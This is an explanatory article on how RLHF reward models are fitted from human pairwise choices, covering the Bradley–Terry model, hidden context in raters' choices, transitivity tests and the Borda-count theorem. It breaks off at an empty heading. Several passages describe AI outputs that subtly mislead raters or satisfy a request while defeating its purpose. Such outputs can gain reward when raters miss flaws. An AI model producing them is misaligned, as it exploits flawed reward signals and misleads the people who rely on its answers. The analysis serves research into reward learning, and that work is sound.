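# Human irrationality as hidden context in preference data for reward learning

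## How pairwise choices become a reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. These people, called raters, compare two outputs at a time and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any output a single score. They then adjust the first model until its outputs score well. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is polite.

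A rater's choices depend on more than the quality of the texts. The rater may be tired, prefer a confident tone, or favour the answer on the left, but the reward model receives only the texts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such influences hidden context. How much they distort the learned reward depends on the model of human choice used to fit it. The usual one, the Bradley-Terry model from 1952, allows for only one human failing, random error.

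### From a click to a trained system

Lambert gives a simple comparison in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The prompt is a request for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A cites Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Answer B attributes the colour to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater clicks A, which adds one row to the dataset containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

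Each row of preference data holds little information. Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers A, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers usually reduce the answer to "A over B" before training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the datasets open to outside analysis often include timestamps and sometimes a code for the rater. They usually lack any record of how long the rater had been working or what she had just read.

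The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training pushes A's number up relative to B's. In the last stage the system under training (the "policy") writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, so the algorithm maximises

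average score − τ × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities of the two models have drifted apart, and τ sets the price of drifting.

A small group of people can supply the comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to label the data for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Their reward-model dataset covered 33,000 prompts, and the last stage of training used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Any habits the contractors had when comparing answers could therefore shape replies to prompts that none of them had judged.

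RLHF is now one of several steps in training a language model. When software can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that they use preferences when there is no right answer. Raters' mistakes are also hardest to catch in these cases.

### What a perfectly rational rater would do

Choices are usually judged irrational by comparison with those of an expected-utility maximiser. This agent gives every possible outcome a number (its utility), weights each number by the probability that a given act leads to that outcome, and picks the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and a dry walk without it is worth 10.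 Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the maximiser takes the umbrella.

A rater faces the same kind of problem with worse information. Someone comparing two answers about drug interactions may not know which is correct or what will happen to a patient who acts on it. Nobody has told her the odds, so she has to estimate them from her own beliefs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lists the cases that matter most for AI safety: a fluent response that subtly misleads, a plan that looks helpful but creates long-term risks, and an output that meets the literal request but defeats its purpose.

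Suppose a confident answer is worth 10 if correct and 0 if wrong, while a cautious answer is worth 6 either way. A rater who thinks the confident answer has a 50% chance of being correct values it at 5 and should pick the cautious one. At 70%, she should pick the confident one. If it turns out to be wrong, she has made a mistake but wasn't irrational. She was irrational if the confident tone alone raised her estimate from 50% to 70% when tone had no bearing on the truth, but her recorded choice is the same whether or not her estimate was rational.

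John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 which preferences fit this picture. Their theorem rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
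- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Anyone who satisfies all four chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and her utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Her choices between gambles also show how strongly she prefers one thing to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

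People break these axioms in predictable ways. Many prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing the 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leads many of them to prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, which violates the independence axiom. Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold for raters: their preferences drift while they label, depend on framing, can form cycles when the material is complex, and have many dimensions that RLHF reduces to one number.

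### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers still need a rule that connects scores to clicks, and it has to tolerate some inconsistency, because raters do not always pick the answer with the higher value. Almost all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then

P(rater picks a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[r(a) − r(b)]))

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the rater picks the higher-scoring answer. At β = 0, she picks it 50% of the time, and as β grows, the probability that she picks it approaches 100%. With β = 1 and scores that differ by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%.

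*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The raters watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and typically answered in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

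As with Elo points, only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Doubling β while halving every score also leaves the predictions unchanged, so many implementations omit β from the formula and let the scale of the scores account for it.

Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. For each comparison the training procedure computes a loss,

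loss = −log P(rater picks the chosen answer over the rejected one)

and adjusts the reward model to lower the average over the whole dataset. With β = 1 and a gap of 1, a click on the higher-scoring answer costs 0.31 and a click on the lower-scoring one costs 1.31. If 73 of 100 raters choose answer A, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by almost exactly 1. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on score differences, and recommends treating the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation that makes no claim that human values really are single numbers.

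Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured strength of preference with gambles. The Bradley–Terry model instead infers it from how often people contradict one another or themselves. If every rater always chose A over B, the data would show which answer they preferred but not by how much, and the best-fitting gap between the two scores would grow without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores to their version of the loss, partly because without one it may have no minimum. Since the size of the gap is estimated from inconsistency, the estimate depends heavily on whether raters are inconsistent in the way the formula assumes.

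### Slips that average out and biases that do not

The formula allows for one kind of irrationality, in which the rater has a stable ranking but sometimes makes mistakes, less often as the reward gap between the answers widens. With β = 1, she picks the worse answer 27% of the time at a gap of 1 and 0.7% of the time at a gap of 5. People also click the wrong button at some constant rate however obvious the answer, so Christiano and colleagues' model assumes a 10% chance that the rater responds at random. The error rate in their model therefore never falls below 5%.

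| Gap in score | Picks the better answer, β = 1 | Same, β = 0.5 | β = 1 with 10% random responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 94% |

Every entry in the table is at least 50%, as it would be for any positive β. Under this model, a rater can sometimes choose the worse answer, but over many choices she cannot favour it.

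Real raters can choose the worse answer more often than the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rater who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a careful answer has a latent utility (its value to the rater apart from any error in judgment) of 2 and a confident answer has a latent utility of 1, but the confident tone makes raters choose as though the second answer were worth 2.5. With β = 1, 62% of them pick the worse answer. Raising β to 2, which makes the raters more rational by the model's definition, increases the share to 73%.

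Random error is deviation from latent utility that averages to zero over many choices, so a larger dataset shrinks its effect. Systematic bias shifts choices in the same direction on average, so more data doesn't remove it. If raters overvalue confidence, going from a hundred comparisons to a million would only make the estimate of that inflated value more precise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes the standard practice of using a fixed β, which treats every departure from the rater's underlying preferences as uniform noise.

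Raters' biases can become part of the reward score without causing a poor fit to the data that would reveal them. Xing proved that a consistent preference for something like brevity or a familiar format can satisfy the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, provided raters pay equal attention to every comparison.

Xing also describes a distortion that can arise even when raters don't prefer the wrong qualities. Raters may split evenly over two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one contains a serious flaw that takes effort to find and most raters, short of time, judged by fluency and length. Xing calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry fit gives both a reward gap near zero, although the true difference is large in the second case.

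### Hidden context

A reward model can detect confidence because it is visible in the text, but some other influences on a rater's choice do not appear there. Hidden context is anything that affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. Formally, it is an extra variable, z, on which the rater's utility depends.

One everyday example is the rater's own state. Near the end of a long shift of distressing material, a rater may favour a soothing reply that she would have found cloying in the morning. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that sustained stress could shift raters' preferences in this way, and they distinguish such states from stable traits like background or belief. Most public evidence of psychological strain in this workforce comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less about people who rank chatbot answers.

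The interface is another source of hidden context. Lambert observes that users can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast, and that little research has examined how small interface changes affect people's behaviour. The standard set-up assumes that the order of the two answers makes no difference, so its formula has no term for any tendency among raters to favour the answer on the left.

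Hidden context can add either noise or bias. If raters' moods vary independently around a stable centre, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect them to act as extra noise, which more labels will dilute. If one vendor's workforce labels under the same deadline, the moods may all shift in one direction, and the shift can remain however many labels are averaged. Likewise, a tendency to choose the answer on the left adds noise when software shuffles the answers, but bias when one system's output always appears on the left.

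### Error and disagreement

Hidden context also includes who the rater is, so calling its effects "error" can mislead. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose makers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The users have made no mistake. They want different things because their circumstances differ, and the reward model has no input for family income.

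Disagreement of this kind can produce the same data as error. Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose A over B. All 100 may share one latent utility, with a gap of 1 in A's favour, and 27 may have chosen B by mistake. Or 73 may firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, with no mistakes. The reward model fits the same gap in both cases.

The two cases differ in how the 27 would respond to more time and better information. A rater who missed a factual mistake would presumably change her answer once someone pointed it out, while a low-income student would still want to hear about the grant. Developers can try to correct for mistakes, but when values clash they have to decide whose preferences should count. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

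Even the test of more time and information depends on the assumption, which Horter and colleagues state openly, that people hold true preferences which bias may obscure. This is easy to accept for a factual mistake, but less obvious for a choice between two poems, where a rater may have had no preference until someone asked her for one.

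## Treating a rater's bias as an unobserved variable

Siththaranjan and colleagues' model of hidden context has no separate term for error, so fatigue, a misread sentence and a low income are all values of the hidden variable z. This makes the model general enough to include the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. But it cannot represent some patterns of choice, including some well-known kinds of human irrationality.

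### Averaging over what nobody recorded

In the ordinary set-up each answer a has one utility, u(a). Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a,z) instead, so that an answer's utility can change with the context, and they assume that z follows some fixed probability distribution. Once z has a value, the rater makes no slips. She picks a if u(a,z) is greater than u(b,z), picks b if it is smaller, and flips a coin if the two are equal. The dataset doesn't contain z, so anyone who studies it sees only

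p(a,b) = the probability, over random draws of z, that u(a,z) > u(b,z)

with ties counting as one half.

All the apparent randomness in the data therefore comes from z. If 80% of the college-admissions chatbot's users come from high-income families, a randomly chosen user rejects the Pell Grant information with probability 0.8, even though each user has a definite preference. A single rater could also produce the 80% figure if she preferred brief answers on four days of the working week and long ones on the fifth.

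The hidden variable can also be the question the rater was answering. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful reply with comparisons in which they chose the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on the combined data has no input that distinguishes the two. A reward model fitted to data mixed in this way ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others.

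### Random error as a special case

To represent a rater who misjudges answers at random, Siththaranjan and colleagues let z be a list of numbers, one for each answer, and set

u(a,z) = μ(a) + z(a)

where μ(a) is the latent utility of a, and each z(a) is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The rater picks a when μ(a) + z(a) exceeds μ(b) + z(b), or equivalently when z(b) − z(a) is less than μ(a) − μ(b). The difference between two such draws is also normal, with variance 2, so

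p(a,b) = Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This is the Thurstone model of noisy choice. At a gap of 1 in latent utility, the rater picks the better answer 76% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model needs noise of a different shape. A Gumbel variable, which statisticians use to describe the largest of many random quantities, falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Write Δ for μ(a) − μ(b). The rater picks a when z(b) is less than z(a) + Δ, and if z(a) happens to equal x, this has probability exp(−e^(−x) e^(−Δ)). To average over x, substitute t = e^(−x), which turns the Gumbel distribution of x into an exponential distribution of t:

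p(a,b) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) · e^(−t·e^(−Δ)) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

That is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. (Gumbel noise has a mean of about 0.58, which cancels because it is added to both answers.) Multiplying every draw by 1/β gives the general formula, so a higher rationality coefficient means the hidden context matters less compared with latent utility.

The Thurstone model, which uses normal noise, and the Bradley–Terry model, which uses Gumbel noise, make nearly the same predictions. If both kinds of noise have the same spread, Thurstone gives 71% at a gap of 1 and 86% at a gap of 2, while Bradley–Terry gives 73% and 88%. It would be hard to distinguish the two models using ordinary preference data.

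The standard model therefore already assumes hidden context, but it requires the disturbances to the two answers to be independent and to follow the same distribution for every answer. A rater's bad mood doesn't meet these conditions, because it can last for hours and may lower the value of every brisk answer while raising the value of every gentle one.

### A state that many raters share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same averaging to changes within one person. Their z is the rater's state while she is labelling, including her emotions and her attention. In each state she follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but with scores that belong to that state, and the dataset contains the average over states. (This still fits the model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, if z contains both the state and the Gumbel noise.)

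Suppose raters under strain supply a fraction f of the labels, and strain raises the probability of choosing a soothing answer by δ. If p₀ is the probability without strain, the probability in the dataset is

p₀ + f × δ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, raters who would have split evenly between two answers now split 53 to 47, and the best-fitting reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12. This shift is small for one pair, but it could recur on every prompt about grief or loneliness.

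This shift is the same size whether or not the raters' states are correlated. Moods that vary independently will still bias the data if strained moods are common and push choices in the same direction. Correlation makes the dataset less informative than one of the same size from independent raters. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters.

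Every number in this calculation is illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, but they have no direct evidence that strain changed anyone's preference labels.

Strain on raters could affect their labels in two ways. Workers might carry it over from content moderation to preference work, in which case the effect should vary with their earlier assignments. Or the preference task might contain distressing prompts, in which case a rater's choices should drift within a session as she reads more of them. The hypothesis would lose support if the distribution of labels stayed stable over time, after controlling for changes in topic, model version and instructions.

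The most direct of their five predictions is that raters prefer unconditional validation more as they see more distressing content. Testing it requires records of individual raters that companies keep private. The pilot study they propose instead uses 200 prompts and three successive training checkpoints of Tulu 3, a public model. It would show whether their measures of emotional style in a model's replies are reliable, but could not show that raters' states caused any difference in that style.

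Developers could easily miss a shift of this kind with the usual quality check, which tests a reward model on labels held back from training. If the same raters produced those labels under the same conditions, the labels contain the same shift, and a reward model that has learned it will score well.

### How inconsistent can a mixture be?

With enough hidden variables, it might seem that one could explain anything. But each value of z gives the rater a single ranking of the answers, and this puts a limit on how inconsistent her choices can look on average. For any three answers a, b and c,

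p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2

The proof takes two lines. At a fixed z, the rater cannot choose a over b, b over c and c over a, because that would require u(a,z) > u(b,z) > u(c,z) > u(a,z). At most two of the three choices occur at each z, so their probabilities, averaged over z, add up to at most 2. (If any of the utilities tie, the sum at that z is 1.5.)

Since p(c,a) = 1 − p(a,c), one can also write this as p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1, which psychologists call the triangle inequality. It tests the random utility model, in which each choice follows some ranking drawn at random. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that with up to five options, if every triple satisfies the inequality, some mixture of rankings produces exactly those probabilities. Six or more options require further inequalities.

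A mixture of rankings can look irrational and still satisfy the inequality. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser two places to meet. She picks the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and always picks the place nearer to where she has been teaching, so her choices on any one day follow a ranking by distance. The three probabilities add up to exactly 2, the most that the inequality allows.

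A cycle with probability 0.6 at each step has a sum of 1.8, so some distribution of z can also produce it. One such mixture splits 80% of the probability equally among the rankings abc, bca and cab, and the other 20% equally among their reverses. A cycle with probability 0.9 at each step has a sum of 2.7, so no distribution of z can produce it.

The inequality also rules out some patterns of choices that look sensible. In the example, the student's friend has an adviser who picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His majority choices form a consistent ranking, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2, so he cannot be following a mixture of rankings. To follow one with the same first two rates, he would have to pick the alumni center over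 the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a preference cycle. Even if raters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a with a probability of only 0.6 each, the model would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which is impossible. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains this limitation and argues for models that score pairs of answers together. If the dataset contains equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, as if raters had no preference among them.

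### Tversky's gamblers

Psychologists have long disputed whether a mixture of rankings can explain people's choices. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce preference cycles. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00 (gamble e). Each step from a to e lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24. The cards stated the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to see.

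Tversky expected some people to ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose by prize. When the gambles were far apart, the difference in probability would be obvious, and these people would choose by probability instead. Someone who does this prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also prefers e to a.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight produced cycles in their majority choices, and for five of them Tversky's statistical test rejected transitivity. One participant described exactly the rule Tversky had in mind, but when asked whether it might make his preferences intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

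Tversky tested whether someone who picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, also picks a over c at least half the time. The adviser with three classrooms fails this test, although each of her choices follows a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore reanalysed his data with the triangle inequality. Six of the eight participants still violated it, but only participant 3 did so by a statistically significant margin. Participant 3 chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time and e over a 75% of the time, for a sum of 2.35, which is above the inequality's limit of 2.

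Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two significantly violated the inequality, and both came from the same person. They concluded that they had found little evidence of intransitive preference, and that most apparent intransitivity was variation between rankings.

The case for describing people's choices as a mixture of rankings has since weakened somewhat. Failing to reject a model after 20 repetitions per pair does not confirm it, and later Bayesian analyses, which directly compare the evidence for and against the inequality, give Tversky more support. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that these analyses found strong evidence against the inequality for three of Tversky's eight participants and for about a quarter of the participants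 in four replications. So a mixture of rankings seems to describe most people in these experiments but fails for a substantial minority. Tversky designed the gambles to elicit intransitive choices, and it is hard to say how often pairs of chatbot answers would do the same.

### When the context depends on the pair

Tversky's rule breaks the model because the pair of gambles determines what the person pays attention to. Something similar could easily happen with text. If one answer is twice as long as the other, the rater may judge by length, but if the answers are equally long, she may judge by tone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles in human preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

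Siththaranjan and colleagues use one distribution of z for all pairs. If each pair could have its own distribution, the model could reproduce the cycle at 0.9 per step by having 90% of the draws for each pair favour the answer that people chose. But the same method can reproduce any choice probabilities, so the model predicts nothing about a pair that raters haven't compared unless somebody specifies how the distribution of z depends on the pair.

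Pooling data makes all this harder to check. A recent test of language models, which now supply some of the preference labels for RLHF, shows why. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven moral principles, six levels of severity and both orders of presentation. Only 13 of the 60 sets of probabilities fitted a mixture of rankings. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five averages fitted, including Gemini's, even though none of its separate sets did.

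Pooling can also create cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces some of the cycles in a model's repeated choices to a mixture of several consistent orderings. A preference dataset that mixes thousands of raters and prompts could therefore contain majority cycles even if no individual rater's preferences are cyclic. It could also pass the triangle test even if its individual raters would fail it.

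### The side of the screen

The assumption that order makes no difference, p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1, is not quite true of raters. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human choices between two responses, raters favoured the second response by 5.1%. Raters may be more impressed by what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that human users had a mild bias towards the right of the screen. The language models that stood in for users had a much stronger bias in the other direction. In one set-up, they ranked the answer in the first position best in 44.9% of trials and the one in the last position best in 7.2%.

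Shuffling the answers turns this bias into noise, and the size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a rater settles a share h of her comparisons by always taking the answer on the left, and otherwise picks a with probability p₀. If a is on the left she picks it with probability (1 − h)p₀ + h, and if it is on the right, with probability (1 − h)p₀. Averaging the two gives

p(a,b) = ½ + (1 − h)(p₀ − ½)

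so shuffling shrinks every probability towards one half. With p₀ = 0.8 and h = 0.4, she picks a 88% of the time on the left and 48% of the time on the right, for an average of 68%. The fitted reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A share of 0.4 is high for a person but ordinary for a language model. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examined models choosing between texts, position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%.

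When the answers appear in random order, a rater's habit of choosing by position fits the hidden-context model again, as if she drew a completely random ranking in a share h of her comparisons. If h is the same for every pair, the reward gaps shrink, but the order of any two answers by reward stays the same. If raters fall back on position mainly when a comparison is difficult, the gap shrinks most for the difficult pairs.

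Shrinkage toward 0.5 can also hide a violation of the triangle inequality. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.9, the probabilities sum to 2.7, which is above the maximum of 2 for any mixture of rankings. If position decides 60% of the choices and the order is random, each 0.9 becomes 0.66. The sum drops to 1.98, and the data look like a mixture of rankings.

### A third answer

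Some interfaces show more than two answers at once, which allows another kind of inconsistency. In the decoy effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a worse version of it is also available. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the classic design, from a 1982 paper by Huber and colleagues. One group chooses between two comparable products. Another group also sees a decoy, which is inferior to one of the products, the target, but not to the other. Few people want the decoy, but the second group chooses the target more often. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists experiments that found the effect with cars, beer and apartments, among other things.

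At any fixed z, a target that ranks above both the competitor and the decoy also ranks above the competitor alone. Adding the decoy therefore can't increase the probability of choosing the target unless it changes the distribution of z. If 50% of people choose the target from two options and 60% choose it from three, the decoy must have changed how they evaluate the target and competitor. One person's switch to the target doesn't prove this, because her z may have changed between the two choices for some other reason.

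The usual extension of Bradley–Terry to larger menus assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two answers stay the same whatever else is on offer. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that human preferences over text violate this assumption, and that training algorithms built on it can reward responses people don't want. Hidden context can explain some of the violations. Suppose half of the raters like detailed answers and half like short ones, so that a detailed answer and a short one each get 50%. Adding a near-copy of the detailed answer splits its supporters, leaving 25% for each detailed answer and 50% for the short one. The extended Bradley–Terry model would give all three answers equal scores and predict a third each.

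Pairwise data cannot show a decoy effect directly, since the rater sees only two answers at a time. But she may remember a clumsy version of one of them from an earlier comparison, and that version could act as a decoy even though the dataset doesn't link the two comparisons. A fixed correction would be hard to design. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that in people the effect depends on exactly how the decoy compares with the other options, and that a badly placed decoy can have no effect or push choices the other way.

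## What a reward model learns when raters' errors are hidden

When raters' choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, training still gives every answer a score, but the scores have to misrepresent some of the choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that these scores rank the answers by Borda count. This ranking agrees with latent utility when the raters' errors have the same distribution for every answer, but errors that are larger for some answers, or that favour some answers, can put a worse answer first.

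### The Borda count theorem

The theorem assumes that the dataset is large enough to give the choice probability p(a,b) exactly for every pair, that developers pick the pairs uniformly at random, and that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives similar answers.

Write σ(x) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and set β = 1. Each pair of answers adds to the loss

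−p(a,b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b,a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))

and each answer adds the penalty on large scores, (λ/2) r(a)². At the minimum of the total, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For answer a this gives

λ r(a) + Σ [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a,c)] = 0

where the sum runs over every other answer c. Each term is the difference between the predicted and the actual probability that a beats c. Without the penalty, the condition means that the model predicts the right average win rate for every answer, even if it is wrong about individual pairs.

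To turn this into a statement about rankings, let each answer also tie with itself, with probability ½, which adds the same amount to the predicted and the actual wins. With n answers, and BC(a) for the Borda count of a, the condition becomes

n × BC(a) = G(r(a)), where G(t) = λt + Σ σ(t − r(c))

and the sum now includes a itself. G is the same function for every answer, and it rises with t because each of its terms does. If BC(a) is greater than BC(b), then G(r(a)) is greater than G(r(b)), so r(a) must be greater than r(b). The same steps in reverse show that a higher score implies a higher Borda count.

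This short version of the proof adapts one by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of what voting theory implies for RLHF. They trace the win-rate condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

The theorem determines the order of the scores but not their sizes. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* goes further for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on raters' choices without a separate reward model. It states that this method raises each answer's probability in proportion to its Borda count, but the proof supports only the claim that answers with higher Borda counts get a larger increase.

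Real reward models violate the assumption of unrestricted scores, because they compute every score from one shared set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, there are datasets in which every rater prefers a to b and the trained model still scores b higher. This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and those that matter most to the overall fit can push this pair the wrong way. Researchers have since extended the result to richer classes of model. A proof that such cases exist doesn't establish how often they occur in large neural networks.

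### When errors are harmless

Suppose a rater judges each answer a by its latent utility μ(a) plus an error ε(a), and the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, as in the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model then ranks the answers by latent utility.

The proof compares Borda counts. Let a have a higher latent utility than b. Against any third answer c, a starts from a higher point than b and is subject to the same kind of error, so it wins at least as often. When a meets b directly, it wins more than half the time, because the difference between two such errors is symmetric around zero. So a has the higher Borda count. (The proof also needs small differences between errors to be possible. Otherwise a small gap in utility might not change anyone's choice.)

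This argument holds even if the Bradley–Terry formula is false. The errors can be normally distributed, uniform or skewed, and the fitted model can get every probability wrong, yet it still ranks the answers correctly. Only the gaps between scores are distorted. Some violations of independence are also harmless. For example, if a good mood makes a rater overvalue both answers by the same amount, the two errors cancel.

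*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula itself holds under a different condition, which is that the chosen and rejected answers to a given prompt are statistically independent. Developers can arrange this by having one system write good answers and another write bad ones. The scores then measure how much more likely the good system is than the bad one to write a given answer. This is useful only if the two systems differ in the qualities developers care about.

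The hardest condition for human raters to meet is probably that their errors have the same distribution for every answer. A rater can judge a two-line reply about opening hours quite accurately but may badly misjudge a page of tax advice.

### Answers that are hard to judge

Consider three answers to a technical question. Answer a is the best, but few raters can follow it. Answer b is nearly as good and easy to follow, and answer c is plainly poor. All errors are normal and average zero, but the errors about a have a standard deviation of 3, against 0.1 for the others. The probability that a beats b is then

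p(a,b) = Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where s(a) is the standard deviation of the errors about a.

| Answer | Latent utility | Standard deviation of error | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 3.0 | (0.50) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.49 | (0.50) | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| c | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.00 | (0.50) | 0.29 |

Answer a wins most comparisons against each of its rivals but still ranks second, because b beats the poor answer every time and a beats it only 63% of the time. This does not require an extreme spread. With the other numbers unchanged, b overtakes a once the standard deviation for a exceeds about 0.78.

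So random error can leave the learned order wrong even with unlimited data, as it does in this example, where every rater's errors average to zero.

The same mechanism can make a bad answer rank higher. If we reverse the signs of the latent utilities, to −1, −0.9 and 0, and keep the same errors, the Borda counts become 0.45, 0.34 and 0.71. The worst answer rises from last to second because so many raters overlook how bad it is. A plan with a well-hidden flaw could benefit in this way, even if as many raters exaggerate the flaw as miss it.

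Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation. They numbered the answers from 0 to 1 and gave each answer below 0.8 a utility equal to its number. An answer numbered a, where a was at least 0.8, had a utility of either 2a or 0 with equal probability, so its average utility was still a. The scores from ordinary preference learning closely matched the Borda counts and differed from average utility. The answer at 1.0 has the highest average utility, but its Borda count works out to 0.55, the same as for the answer at 0.45.

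### Bias that more data does not remove

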